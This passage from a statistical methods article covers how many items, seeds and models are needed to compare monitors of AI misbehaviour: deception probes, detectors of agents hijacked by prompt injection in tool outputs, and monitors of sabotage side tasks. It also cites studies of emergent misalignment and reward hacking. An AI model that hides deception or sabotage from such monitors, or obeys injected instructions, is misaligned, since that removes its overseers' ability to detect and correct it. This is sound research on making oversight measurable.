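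As with the prompt wordings in Messing's study, the percentages also depend on which alternatives the researchers include. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 new instruction pairs, seven of them controls that target behaviour other than deception, but tried only three layers. If a more varied set of instructions had doubled the variance from this source, the unexplained share would have fallen from 23.6% to 13.8%, even though the amount of unexplained variance stayed the same. Researchers who want to use these shares to plan a study therefore also need to know the total variance.

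The instruction pair was the largest source of variation in the study, so the result supports treating it as a random factor when the claim is about deception probes in general. Prompted monitors may be less sensitive to the choice of prompt. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts for their Gemini monitors and found no significant improvement.

The choice of test set affects the score even more than the seed does. With the default instruction pair, the deception probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.165 between them. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model has to convince someone of a falsehood and 0.374, below chance, on questions that put the model under pressure to lie.

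### From one monitored model to another

The four models in the Scruples experiment allow a rough estimate of how much the difference between two monitors varies between models. The table shows the AUROC of the monitor with original access minus that of each alternative, averaged over five seeds. The last alternative needs no training and scores each answer by how strongly the model preferred it to the other option.

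| Alternative | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different chat format | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| Added system prompt | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| Paraphrased text | 0.084 | 0.074 | 0.067 | 0.102 | 0.015 |
| Strength of preference | 0.046 | 0.013 | 0.043 | 0.022 | 0.016 |

For the different chat format, the standard deviation between seeds is also about 0.004 to 0.005. But averaging over five seeds reduces this to about 0.002 for each model, without reducing the variation between models. More seeds would therefore add little precision to a claim about models in general.

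On the code task, which monitor scores higher depends on the model, so testing only one model would have given a misleading picture of the other. The monitor with original access beats strength of preference by 0.385 on Qwen3-14B but trails it by 0.024 on Gemma-4-12B, where the interval for the difference includes zero. Oldfield and colleagues suspect that the Gemma monitor had too little training data, since fewer than half as many examples were available. That could explain why the monitor scores 0.80 on Gemma and 0.94 on Qwen, but not why strength of preference, which isn't trained, rises from 0.56 on Qwen to 0.82 on Gemma.

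### Retraining the monitored model

A model can change considerably when it is retrained. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task such as writing insecure code also becomes hostile or deceptive on unrelated questions. They trained 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two seeds each. A language model rated 720 responses from each trained model from 0 to 10, and the effect is the difference in average rating between the insecure-code and secure-code versions.

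Only two of the 12 models showed a significant effect with both seeds. Another three showed one with only one seed, so the conclusion depended on the training run for a quarter of the models. The table lists these five models.

| Model | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 |
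| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 |

Pooling the five pairs gives a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.66 rating points. This covers only models that show the effect with at least one seed, since the paper does not list the others' effects by seed. The second seed gave the larger effect in all five models. If the seeds were unrelated across models, the same seed would give the larger effect in all five in only one of 16 such studies. One possible reason is that a seed puts the training examples in the same order for every model. If so, the seeds are not fully nested within models, although the variance formula assumes they are.

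The timing of misalignment also varied between the two runs of Qwen3-235B. The last checkpoint without detectable misalignment was at step 12 of 40 in one run, but the other still had such a checkpoint at step 24. Between those steps, the behaviour being monitored could be quite different depending on the seed.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, encountered the same problem in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-8B to decide when an assistant should join a group conversation. One reward counted only correct decisions, and the other added a bonus when the model's decision depended on its written reasoning. On 400 test items, the two trained models had macro-F1 scores (the average of F1 over the two decisions) of 0.520 and 0.549, compared with 0.536 before training. When the researchers repeated one objective with different seeds, the scores varied by at least as much as these differences,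 so they treat the three results as indistinguishable. They warn that with only one training run per objective, seed variance can look like an effect of the objective.

Both studies measure behaviour, not monitor accuracy. A run with more misbehaviour gives a monitor more positive items, and perhaps more blatant ones, but any effect that helps A and B equally cancels out when they are compared. The 0.66 rating points therefore should not be used in the variance formula for two monitors. The correct input is the spread in A's advantage over B when both monitors judge several independently trained copies of the same model. None of the estimates above comes from such an experiment, so a team making a claim about a training recipe has to measure this spread or state what value it assumes.

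### Standard deviations for planning

Most of these values come from very few runs, so they are starting points. With five runs and normally distributed effects, the true standard deviation could be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. With four models, the upper limit rises to 3.7 times. A cautious planner would choose the row whose measure and degree of distribution shift are closest to those of the planned study, then check whether the study would still have enough power if the true value were twice as large.

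| What varies | Measure and test data | Runs | Standard deviation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor seed, one probe | AUROC, 12 classification tasks | 100 | about 0.004, converted from the best-minus-median gap | Kramár and colleagues |
| Monitor seed and data split, difference between two monitors | AUROC, Scruples | 5 | 0.003 to 0.009 | Oldfield and colleagues |
| Monitor seed and data split, difference between two monitors | AUROC, code task | 5 | 0.006 to 0.023 | Oldfield and colleagues |
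| Monitor seed, one probe, familiar data | PRR, SciQ | 5 | 0.03 | Stacey and colleagues |
| Monitor seed, one probe, unfamiliar task | PRR, SciQ | 5 | 0.10 to 0.18 | Stacey and colleagues |
| Monitored model, difference between two monitors | AUROC, Scruples | 4 models, 5 monitor seeds each | 0.004 to 0.016 | Oldfield and colleagues |
| Seed of the monitored model, behaviour only | Alignment rating, 0 to 10 | 2 for each of 5 models | 0.66 | Schreiber and Goldstein |

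## How many evaluation items are needed?

The calculation is simplest for a claim about only two finished monitors and one trained model, because only the items and the sampled responses vary. For claims that cover more models or training runs, the numbers below are minimums, since adding items doesn't reduce the error from the choice of models and training runs.

### Sample size from the discordance rate

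The discordance rate is the share of items on which exactly one of the two monitors is right. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only these items. Let b be the number of items on which only A is right and c the number on which only B is right. If the monitors are equally accurate, each discordant item is a coin toss between them, so b − c has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about √(b + c). The test statistic is

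z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and the difference is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. In the earlier example with 500 sabotage transcripts, b was 40 and c was 20, so z is 20/√60, or 2.58.

The sample size follows from the same expression. With n items, we expect b − c to be n times the true difference in accuracy and b + c to be n times the discordance rate. The expected z is therefore about the difference times √(n / discordance rate). As before, 80% power requires an expected z of 2.80 (2.802 before rounding). Squaring this and solving for n gives

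n ≈ 7.85 × discordance rate / difference²

Suppose monitor A is right on 88% of items, monitor B is right on 85%, and they disagree on 12%. Then only A is right on 7.5% of items, and only B is right on 4.5%. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.12 / 0.03², or about 1,050 shared items. If each monitor had its own set of items, the sum of the two variances, 0.88 × 0.12 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.233, would replace the discordance rate of 0.12. Each monitor would need about 2,030 items, for a total of about 4,060.

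The table gives the number of shared items for other illustrative values. Halving the difference quadruples the number.

| Discordance rate | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 980 | 440 | 160 |
| 12% | 9,400 | 2,400 | 1,050 | 380 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 1,700 | 630 |

The planner has to estimate the discordance rate before the study. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, a paper on medical tests, gives limits for this rate. The rate can't be smaller than the difference itself, here 3%. The upper limit is the rate for monitors that make their errors independently, here 23.4%, although monitors with opposite weaknesses could exceed it. Between these limits, the required number of items ranges from about 260 to 2,040, so running both monitors on a hundred or two pilot items to estimate the rate is worthwhile.

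Without a pilot, a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) can help. Wang compared many pairs of language models on the same questions and found that the variance of the per-question difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of the models. At 85% accuracy this is 0.128, close to the 12% in the example. The rule comes from models that answer questions, but a probe and a text monitor use different evidence and could disagree more often.

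### The method in language-model evaluation

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) applied McNemar's test to the language benchmarks of the time. For MRPC, a test of 1,725 sentence pairs, they estimated a minimum detectable effect of 1.62 points, while papers claimed an average improvement of 0.63 points.

The main source for today's evaluations is *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). It replaces the discordance rate in the formula above with the variance of the score difference per question, so the formula also covers scores that aren't simply right or wrong. With a variance of 1/9 and a difference of 3 points, the formula gives 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000. For right-or-wrong scores, the variance is the discordance rate minus the squared difference, which changes the result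 in the example by less than 1%.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examines whether public leaderboards use enough questions to detect the gaps they display. It calls a pair of models unresolved if the benchmark has fewer questions than would give 80% power for a gap of the observed size. Among 40 comparisons between five open models on four benchmarks, 11 were unresolved, including all seven comparisons with gaps of up to 2 points and none with gaps above 5 points. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were unresolved.

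An unresolved gap can still be statistically significant. Two models differed by 0.46 points on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, with a p-value of 0.049 and a ratio of about one half. For a single pair, the ratio is only another way to write z, and it reaches 1 when z reaches 2.80. Kotawala acknowledges that it adds no information to the p-value. The formula is more useful for planning a study around a difference chosen in advance. Kotawala tested this use by drawing samples of the calculated size from real results for three pairs of models. McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples.

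Kotawala also describes an error that halves the calculated number of items. The planner starts from a formula that includes the random error of only one score, then reduces the result for the correlation between the two scores. In the example with 85% and 88%, this would give about 520 items instead of 1,050. A planner can check a calculator by entering these two accuracies for separate item sets, which should give about 2,030 items per monitor. It is also easy to overestimate the number of items. The software library presented in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) calculates power by default with a formula for separate sets, so it overestimates the number needed when the monitors share items. Its simulation mode accepts a correlation.

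When there are few discordant items, the coin-toss probability has to be calculated exactly. Six discordant items that all favour A give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031, while five give 0.063, so no exact test can find a significant difference with fewer than six. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) applies this minimum to tests of methods for making AI agents more reliable. With 60 tasks, six is 10%, which the paper treats as the minimum detectable effect. But a method that fixed 10% of tasks on average and broke none would produce six or more discordant items only 56% of the time, and 80% power requires an improvement of about 13 points. A true improvement of 5 points would be significant in only 7.9% of 60-task studies. Detecting it with 80% power would take 157 tasks, which the simple formula also gives.

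The exact test is also somewhat too conservative. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 items and a target power of 80%, the exact test had a median power of 76%. The median was 79% for both the ordinary test and the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* also finds that the ordinary and mid-p versions need fewer items than the exact test.

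### Rare positives and rare false alarms

Recall depends only on positive items. If two monitors have recalls of 88% and 85% and disagree on 12% of positives, a study needs about 1,050 positives to detect the difference. If 5% of transcripts are positive, the study has to collect about 21,000 transcripts. Comparing true negative rates with the same values and disagreement would take only about 1,100 transcripts.

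Reviewers can find out which monitor has the higher recall without labelling all 21,000 transcripts. A positive that both monitors catch or both miss affects neither b nor c, so McNemar's test requires labels only for the transcripts that exactly one monitor flags. To express the difference in percentage points, reviewers also need an estimate of the total number of positives. Alternatively, researchers can produce positives deliberately, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did with their hidden side tasks. This requires fewer transcripts, but the result then applies to the kind of misbehaviour they induced.

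When misbehaviour is rare, a monitor needs a very low false positive rate, which is hard to measure. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested monitors that look for agents hijacked by instructions hidden in tool outputs. One had an AUROC of 0.879 and caught 77% of hijacked sessions, but also flagged 19% of sessions that were not hijacked. If 2% of sessions are hijacked, it raises about 12 false alarms for every correct one.

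Suppose two monitors have false positive rates of 0.1% and 0.2%. Their variances sum to 0.0030 and the squared difference between the rates is 0.000001, so a study with separate item sets needs about 23,500 negatives per monitor. We would expect only about 24 false alarms from one monitor and 47 from the other. Running both monitors on the same transcripts reduces the number needed to the extent that their false alarms overlap. If their false alarms are independent, the paired study still needs about 23,500 negatives, but if the worse monitor also flags every negative that the better one flags, about 7,900 are enough.

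A small test set can't establish a low false positive rate, even if the monitor makes no mistakes on it. One of the monitors that Abbasi and colleagues trained flagged none of 825 negative sessions, but the 95% upper limit for its false positive rate is still 0.4%. At that limit, nearly a quarter of its alarms could be false if 2% of sessions are hijacked.

### Comparing AUROCs

McNemar's test needs yes-or-no verdicts. For scores, the usual method is DeLong's test, which Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues published in 1988. AUROC is an average over pairs of one positive and one negative item, and these pairs aren't independent because each item occurs in many of them. The test therefore works item by item:

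1. For each positive item, calculate the share of negatives that score lower, first with A's scores and then with B's, and subtract the second share from the first.
2. For each negative item, do the same with the share of positives that score higher.
3. Divide the variance of the differences in step 1 by the number of positives and the variance of those in step 2 by the number of negatives. The sum is the variance of the difference in AUROC.
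4. Divide the difference in AUROC by the square root of this variance to get z.

Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, explain that the test compares two finished models on one test set that neither was trained on. In their simulations of this setting, the false positive rate was close to 5% even with 50 positives and 50 negatives.

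DeLong's test is invalid when researchers pool results from cross-validation, which means repeatedly retraining a probe on most of the data and testing it on the rest. The training sets overlap, so the results depend on one another. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) used cross-validation to compare methods with equal expected performance. The test wrongly found a significant difference in 21% of cases after one round of ten splits and in 77% after thirty rounds.

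The sample size is again a variance divided by a squared difference, and *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives the formula in terms of the number of positives. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.977 for their best probe and text monitor on SHADE-Arena. A new study would need about 740 positives and 740 negatives to detect this difference, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two estimates and using Hanley and McNeil's approximation for the variance. These items would have to be independent, and steps from the same episode are not.

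A developer who can tolerate few false alarms cares only about the left end of the curve, where the false positive rate is low. *pROC*, another R package, can compare the areas under the curves over a limited range of false positive rates. It resamples the items with replacement, 2,000 times by default, and uses the standard deviation of the resulting differences in area as the standard error.

### The error in the threshold

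Researchers often compare monitors by their recall at a fixed false positive rate such as 1%, as McKenzie and colleagues did. They have to estimate the threshold from a finite sample of negatives, which adds error. If they set it to flag the 10 highest-scoring of 1,000 negatives, the true false positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%.

The effect on recall depends on the slope of the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. If recall rises by 5 points for each additional point of false positives, a standard error of 0.3 points in the threshold's false positive rate adds an error of about 1.6 points to recall. For a recall of 85%, the sampling error from 1,050 positives is only 1.1 points. With 10,000 negatives, the error from the threshold falls to 0.5 points. If both monitors get their thresholds from the same negatives and give high scores to the same ones,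 some of this error cancels in the comparison.

Whether to include the error in estimating the threshold depends on the claim. If a monitor will be deployed with a threshold it already has, the threshold is fixed and only the test items vary. If the claim is about recall at a 1% false positive rate, the threshold is an estimate, and its error adds to the uncertainty in recall.

A threshold can also miss its target because the test data differ from the data used to set it. Abbasi and colleagues set thresholds to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. On the test data, a small neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls caught only 68%. A model tends to do better on its training examples than on new ones, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

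### Items from the same scenario

The formulas assume independent items, but researchers often build many items from one scenario by changing names, tools or instructions. If something about the scenario favours A, it probably favours A in most of the variants. The design effect measures how much this increases the variance of the average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items per scenario and ρ is the correlation between two items from the same scenario. When comparing monitors, ρ is the correlation between the two items' values of d, which is 1 if only A is right and −1 if only B is right. With 20 items per scenario and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, so 1,000 items provide as much information as about 208 independent items (1,000/4.8). The study that needed 1,050 independent items would need about 5,000 items from 252 scenarios.

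Writing more variants helps very little. The 1,000 items come from 50 scenarios, and with ρ = 0.2, even unlimited variants of these scenarios would be equivalent to at most 50/0.2 = 250 independent items. The 700 episodes from SHADE-Arena come from 14 scenarios. If ρ were also 0.2 there and each scenario had the same number of episodes, the 700 episodes would be equivalent to about 65 independent ones for a claim that extends to new scenarios.

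Miller measured the effect of grouped questions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each text passage, the standard error that accounts for grouping was 3.05 times the ordinary one, a design effect of 9.3. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. These ratios apply to a single model's score. The effect is often smaller in a paired comparison because shared difficulty cancels out.

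Correcting for clustering can also greatly increase the number of items needed. Kotawala grouped the MMLU-Pro questions by their 14 subjects, with about 859 questions each. The median correlation of the paired differences within a subject was only 0.001, but with groups this large the design effect was still 1.88. The gap between the fourth- and fifth-ranked models was concentrated in certain subjects, and a correlation of 0.036 raised the requirement from 432 questions to about 13,600. With the correction, 6 of the 9 pairs of models with neighbouring ranks were unresolved instead of 4. The correction treats the 14 subjects as a sample from a larger set of possible subjects, so a claim about these 14 alone doesn't require it.

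### Several responses to each item

A team with few items can have the monitored model respond to each one several times. Miller's full formula shows how much this helps when two models answer the same questions:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K) / difference²

K is the number of responses per question from each model. The two σ² terms measure the random variation between a model's responses to the same question, and ω² measures how much the expected difference between the models varies from question to question. Raising K reduces only the contribution of the σ² terms. In Miller's example with 198 questions, ω² = 1/9 and both σ² = 1/6, going from one response per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points, and unlimited responses would lower it only to 6.6. Using 1,980 questions with one response each, which takes as many responses as the ten-response design,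 would lower it to 4.2 points.

When two monitors judge the same transcripts, using more transcripts per item reduces the effect of variation in d between transcripts of the same item, and of any randomness in a prompted monitor's verdicts. In the illustrative study with three models, the item and model-by-item components were 0.02 each and the residual was 0.10. To detect a difference of 3 points with one training run, a team would need about 1,220 items with one transcript each or about 520 items with five each. The second design requires about 2,600 transcripts, so it is worthwhile only if writing an item costs much more than running the model. The reduction in items could also be smaller, because the residual includes an item's tendency to favour A in that particular run, which more transcripts don't average out.

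Wang compared the two kinds of variation in practice, calling them data noise (from the choice of questions) and prediction noise (from the randomness of responses). On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of a typical pair of models with about 50% accuracy needs an observed difference of 12 points to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many responses lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. For 80% power, the true difference has to be about 1.4 times the threshold.

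Averaging responses helped more when the two models being compared were versions that started from the same checkpoint. On the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from the choice of tasks was about one sixth of the error from random responses. Averaging 36 responses per task would therefore let a study detect differences about a quarter as large as it could with one response per task. Wang's data all come from tests of whether a model answers correctly. Averaging may help less when comparing two monitors that read the same transcripts, because they share much of the response noise.

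A pilot study with several responses per item can estimate both kinds of variation, but the variance of the item averages still contains σ²/K, which the analyst must subtract. When Wang skipped this step with five responses per question on a mathematics test, the estimates had errors of about 70% even with 2,000 questions.

Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the randomness. Miller gives an example in which the variance between questions triples at temperature 0, because the model always correctly answers questions it previously got right 60% of the time and never those it got right 40% of the time. If a prompted monitor gives its verdict without reasoning first, researchers can use the probability it assigns to "yes" as its score, which removes sampling noise without changing the temperature. If it reasons first, they can sample several verdicts and average them. The analyst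 should average all responses to an item before calculating the standard error, because repeated responses to the same item don't count as separate items.

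## How many training seeds and models are needed?

For a claim about a training recipe or about models in general, the sample size is the number of runs or models. The power calculation is the same as for items, but an evaluation may have a thousand items and only three to ten runs. Some approximations from the last section are inaccurate for samples this small.

### Separate runs for each method

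Suppose A and B are two methods for training a monitor, and researchers train each one R times. If a method's accuracy has a standard deviation of σ between runs, the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2σ²/R. For 80% power the true difference Δ has to be 2.80 standard errors, which gives

R ≈ 2 × 7.85 × σ² / Δ² runs per method

The formula applies to any two training recipes. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book about training language models with automatically checked rewards, Verma (2026) reports a σ of about 0.05, or 5 points of accuracy. With that σ, detecting a 5-point gain requires 16 runs per recipe, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain about 99, or almost 200 runs for both recipes together. Researchers usually report such gains from one run or three. In the caption of one table, Verma calls a 5-point gain defensible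 after three runs, although the table lists 16. With three runs per recipe, the power to detect that gain is only about 16%.

The σ in the formula is the standard deviation between independent runs. Verma stresses that the variation between checkpoints of one run can't be used instead. Those checkpoints share their starting parameters and most of their training data, so a lucky run can have good checkpoints throughout.

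Because R depends on σ², reducing the spread greatly reduces the number of runs needed. In one of Verma's comparisons, a version with weights compressed to 4 bits had about a third of the spread of the ordinary version, so it needed about 7 runs instead of 56. The smaller number applies only to claims about the compressed version.

### Both monitors on every run

When the runs train the monitored model, A and B can both judge every run. The relevant spread is then σ_d, the standard deviation of A's advantage over B between runs, and the total number of runs is

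R ≈ 7.85 × σ_d² / Δ²

Detecting a true advantage of σ_d requires 8 runs by this formula, and detecting an advantage of σ_d/2 requires 32. The small-sample correction described below raises these numbers to 10 and 34.

Suppose each monitor's accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points across runs, and we want to detect a 3-point difference. With separate runs and the same correction, each monitor needs 45 runs, or 90 in total. If both monitors judge the same runs and their scores are uncorrelated, 46 runs are enough, because each run is used for both. If the correlation is 0.8, σ_d falls to 3.2 points and 11 runs are enough.

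When the runs train the monitors themselves, researchers can pair A and B by giving them the same seed and data split. This can shrink the spread of the difference considerably, as the comparison by Oldfield and colleagues showed. Pairing reduces the number of runs needed only if the shared seed or split moves both scores in the same direction.

A test across runs treats the items as fixed. The variation between runs already includes the noise from individual responses, but not an item's tendency to favour A in every run, so generalising to new items as well requires adding the item term from the variance formula.

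### The correction for few runs

Using a multiplier of 1.96 assumes we know the standard deviation. With three runs we have only a rough estimate, and when that estimate is too small by chance, a trivial difference looks significant. The t distribution corrects for this with a larger multiplier, 4.30 for three runs and 2.26 for ten.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) gives an example with three seeds, from a pilot that trained models on pairs of better and worse responses. The paired differences were 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, with a mean of 0.023 and a standard error of 0.011. With the t multiplier, the 95% interval runs from −0.023 to 0.069. With 1.96, it would have run from 0.002 to 0.044, and the result would have looked significant. The paper adds that the wide interval isn't evidence that the two conditions are equal. To show that they are, researchers would have to define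 in advance a range of differences too small to matter, and the whole interval would have to lie within it.

For planning, a simple approximation is to add two runs to the result of the paired formula, or one run per method to the result of the unpaired one. This works well down to about six runs, but below that it underestimates the number needed. For example, when the true difference is twice the spread, the corrected formula gives four runs, but 80% power requires five.

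The table lists the smallest difference that a paired study with a given number of runs can detect with 80% power, using a t test.

| Runs | t multiplier | Smallest detectable difference | Smallest p in a two-sided sign-flip test | True spread, as a multiple of the estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 3.3 × σ_d | 0.25 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.7 × σ_d | 0.0625 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
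| 6 | 2.57 | 1.4 × σ_d | 0.031 | 0.62 to 2.5 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 1.0 × σ_d | 0.002 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.66 × σ_d | below 0.0001 | 0.76 to 1.5 |

### Tests that don't assume a normal distribution

The t test assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, which nobody can check with three to five values. The sign-flip test doesn't need this assumption. If A and B are equally good and interchangeable within each run, each difference was just as likely to have the opposite sign. The test therefore tries every combination of signs and counts how many give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains the method using six pairs from an experiment by Charles Darwin. The method goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher.

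If all differences favour A, only the observed combination of signs and its mirror image are that extreme. The minimum p-value is then the same as in the exact McNemar test with as many discordant items as there are pairs. It is 0.031 for six pairs and 0.0625 for five, so the two-sided test cannot be significant at the 5% level with five pairs. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) derives this minimum for any number of pairs and uses eight, which gives 0.008.

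This limit affects *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025), a protocol for evaluating small improvements. It accepts an improvement only if a resampling interval lies above zero and the sign-flip p-value is below 0.05. The paper describes the test as conservative for very few runs and presents this as a useful safeguard against weak claims. But with five runs or fewer, the rule would almost never accept an improvement, however large.

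Some papers instead report that an effect appeared in all five seeds, as *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (Mahmood, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does for models of people's daily behaviour trained on sensor data. Five out of five gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0625 (one-sided 0.031), which is modest evidence on its own. The study has further support because it also resampled participants when computing its intervals and repeated its main test on a second dataset.

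A t test can give a much smaller p-value than a sign-flip test on the same data. If A's advantage is 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 points in three runs, the t test gives about 0.0001 and the sign-flip test gives 0.25. The t test's p-value is so small because the spread between runs is estimated from three close values, which is reasonable only if no run ever turns out very differently.

In some experiments, one training run turns out very differently from the rest. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a checkpoint of the open model OLMo-2 in 16 separate runs with random rewards, to see what it could learn without information about which answers were correct. Its accuracy on arithmetic problems started at 13.5% and rose by an average of 4.5 percentage points. But one run reached 80%, and the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. A team that had done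 only five of these runs would have had a 69% chance of missing the exceptional one and concluding that the training did almost nothing.

Reinforcement learning researchers met these problems before language models were common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings, split into two groups of five. A t test found a difference between the groups with a p-value of 0.0016. A permutation test over all 252 ways to form the two groups could not have given a p-value below 0.008, so the smaller value depends on the t test's assumptions. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) then calculated how many seeds the t test and bootstrap intervals require, and warned that the real error rates can differ from the stated ones when the assumptions fail.

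### The uncertainty of an estimated spread

Every calculation so far needs a value for the spread, which planners often estimate from a pilot of three to five runs. The required number of runs grows with the square of the spread, so errors in the estimate are magnified. After three pilot runs, the number actually required could be 0.27 to 40 times the calculated number.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. At 90% power, which replaces 7.85 in the formula with 10.5, they calculate that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Their 95% interval for the standard deviation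 is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Over that interval, the number of runs per recipe needed to detect the 6.3-point effect ranges from 3 to about 400.

The interval assumes normally distributed scores, but two scores near 76 and one near 69 could also mean that training occasionally fails. The low-scoring run omitted the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other runs. Other measures barely changed, and all three models almost always reasoned in Greek. The spread in accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the spread in another measure, even across the same three runs.

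A cautious planner can assume a spread that the true spread probably doesn't exceed. After five pilot runs, the true spread has a one-in-five chance of being more than 1.6 times the estimate. If the planner assumes 1.6 times the estimate, detecting a difference equal to the estimated spread takes about 21 paired runs instead of 10.

### From runs to models

The same formulas apply to a claim about models in general, with models as the units. If each monitor is equally likely to win on each model, the probability that one of them wins on all three models is 2 × (1/2)³, so three wins out of three for A give a p-value of 0.25. Six wins out of six are significant at the 5% level. If A loses on one model, it needs eight wins, since seven wins out of eight give a p-value of 0.07 and eight out of nine give 0.04.

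The size of the advantage carries more information than a count of wins, but with only three models the t multiplier is still 4.30. In the illustrative study with three models and three training runs of each, A's average advantage varies between models with a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. Most of this variation comes from the models themselves, and the rest comes from seeds, items and responses. The power to detect a true advantage of 4 points was about 45% using the normal distribution, but it is about 20% with the t test. The smallest difference the study would detect with 80% power is almost 12 points. Detecting 4 points with the same power would take nine models with three runs each.

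### An interval for the next model

A confidence interval for the average advantage doesn't say what to expect on a particular new model. That takes a prediction interval, which adds the spread between models to the uncertainty of the average. For M models with a standard deviation of s between them, it is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/M)

On the moral-judgement task from Oldfield and colleagues, the monitor with original access beat the control with an added system prompt by an average of 0.012 AUROC over four models, with a standard deviation of 0.007. The t multiplier for four models is 3.18, so the confidence interval for the average advantage runs from 0.001 to 0.024, which excludes zero. The prediction interval for a fifth model runs from −0.013 to 0.038, so the control could well be better on that model.

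Testing more models narrows the confidence interval towards zero width, but the prediction interval always extends at least about two between-model standard deviations on either side of the average. Even if we knew that A's average advantage over B was 4 points, with a standard deviation of 3 points between models, B would still be the better monitor on about 9% of models.

A prediction interval also assumes that the new model comes from the same population as the tested ones. This assumption is questionable in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026). Marosi and Antal removed certain topics from the training data of models with 20 to 300 million parameters and measured how much of that data the models later needed to catch up. They then compared the resulting 95% prediction interval with a model of 7 billion parameters. The interval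 accounts for chance variation among small models, but not for the possibility that the relationship changes with model size, which only a test on large models can rule out.

### Relatives, distilled models and checkpoints

These calculations treat models as independent, but models from one developer often share training data and methods, and a model distilled from another learns from its outputs and may pick up its way of reasoning. If a text monitor does well on one model because the reasoning is explicit, it will probably do well on a related model too. The design effect for items from the same scenario also applies to related models. For example, six models from two families of three, with a correlation of 0.6 within each family, carry as much information about the average as 2.7 unrelated models.

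The four models used for the prediction interval were two Qwens and two Gemmas. Averaging within each family leaves only two values, 0.016 and 0.0085, and raises the t multiplier to 12.7. The confidence interval for the average advantage then runs from −0.035 to 0.060. This is the extreme case, in which the claim covers new families but the evidence comes from only two.

Checkpoints from one training run are related even more closely, although they can behave very differently. Mao and colleagues gave the same responses and the same random rewards to two OLMo-2 checkpoints only 5 billion training tokens apart, one from before a change in the training data and one from after it. The earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. This comparison shows something about how one model develops, but it can't show how a second run of the same recipe would have turned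 out.

Researchers who use several checkpoints from the same training run can account for their shared origin in the analysis. In a further experiment, Marosi and Antal started 312 training runs from checkpoints of 27 source runs. Their statistical model includes a random effect for each source run, so runs from the same source aren't treated as independent. A simpler remedy is to keep one member of each group. Mahmood and colleagues had 87 records from people in 44 shared homes. Everyone in a home produced the same sensor data, so the researchers kept one record per home.

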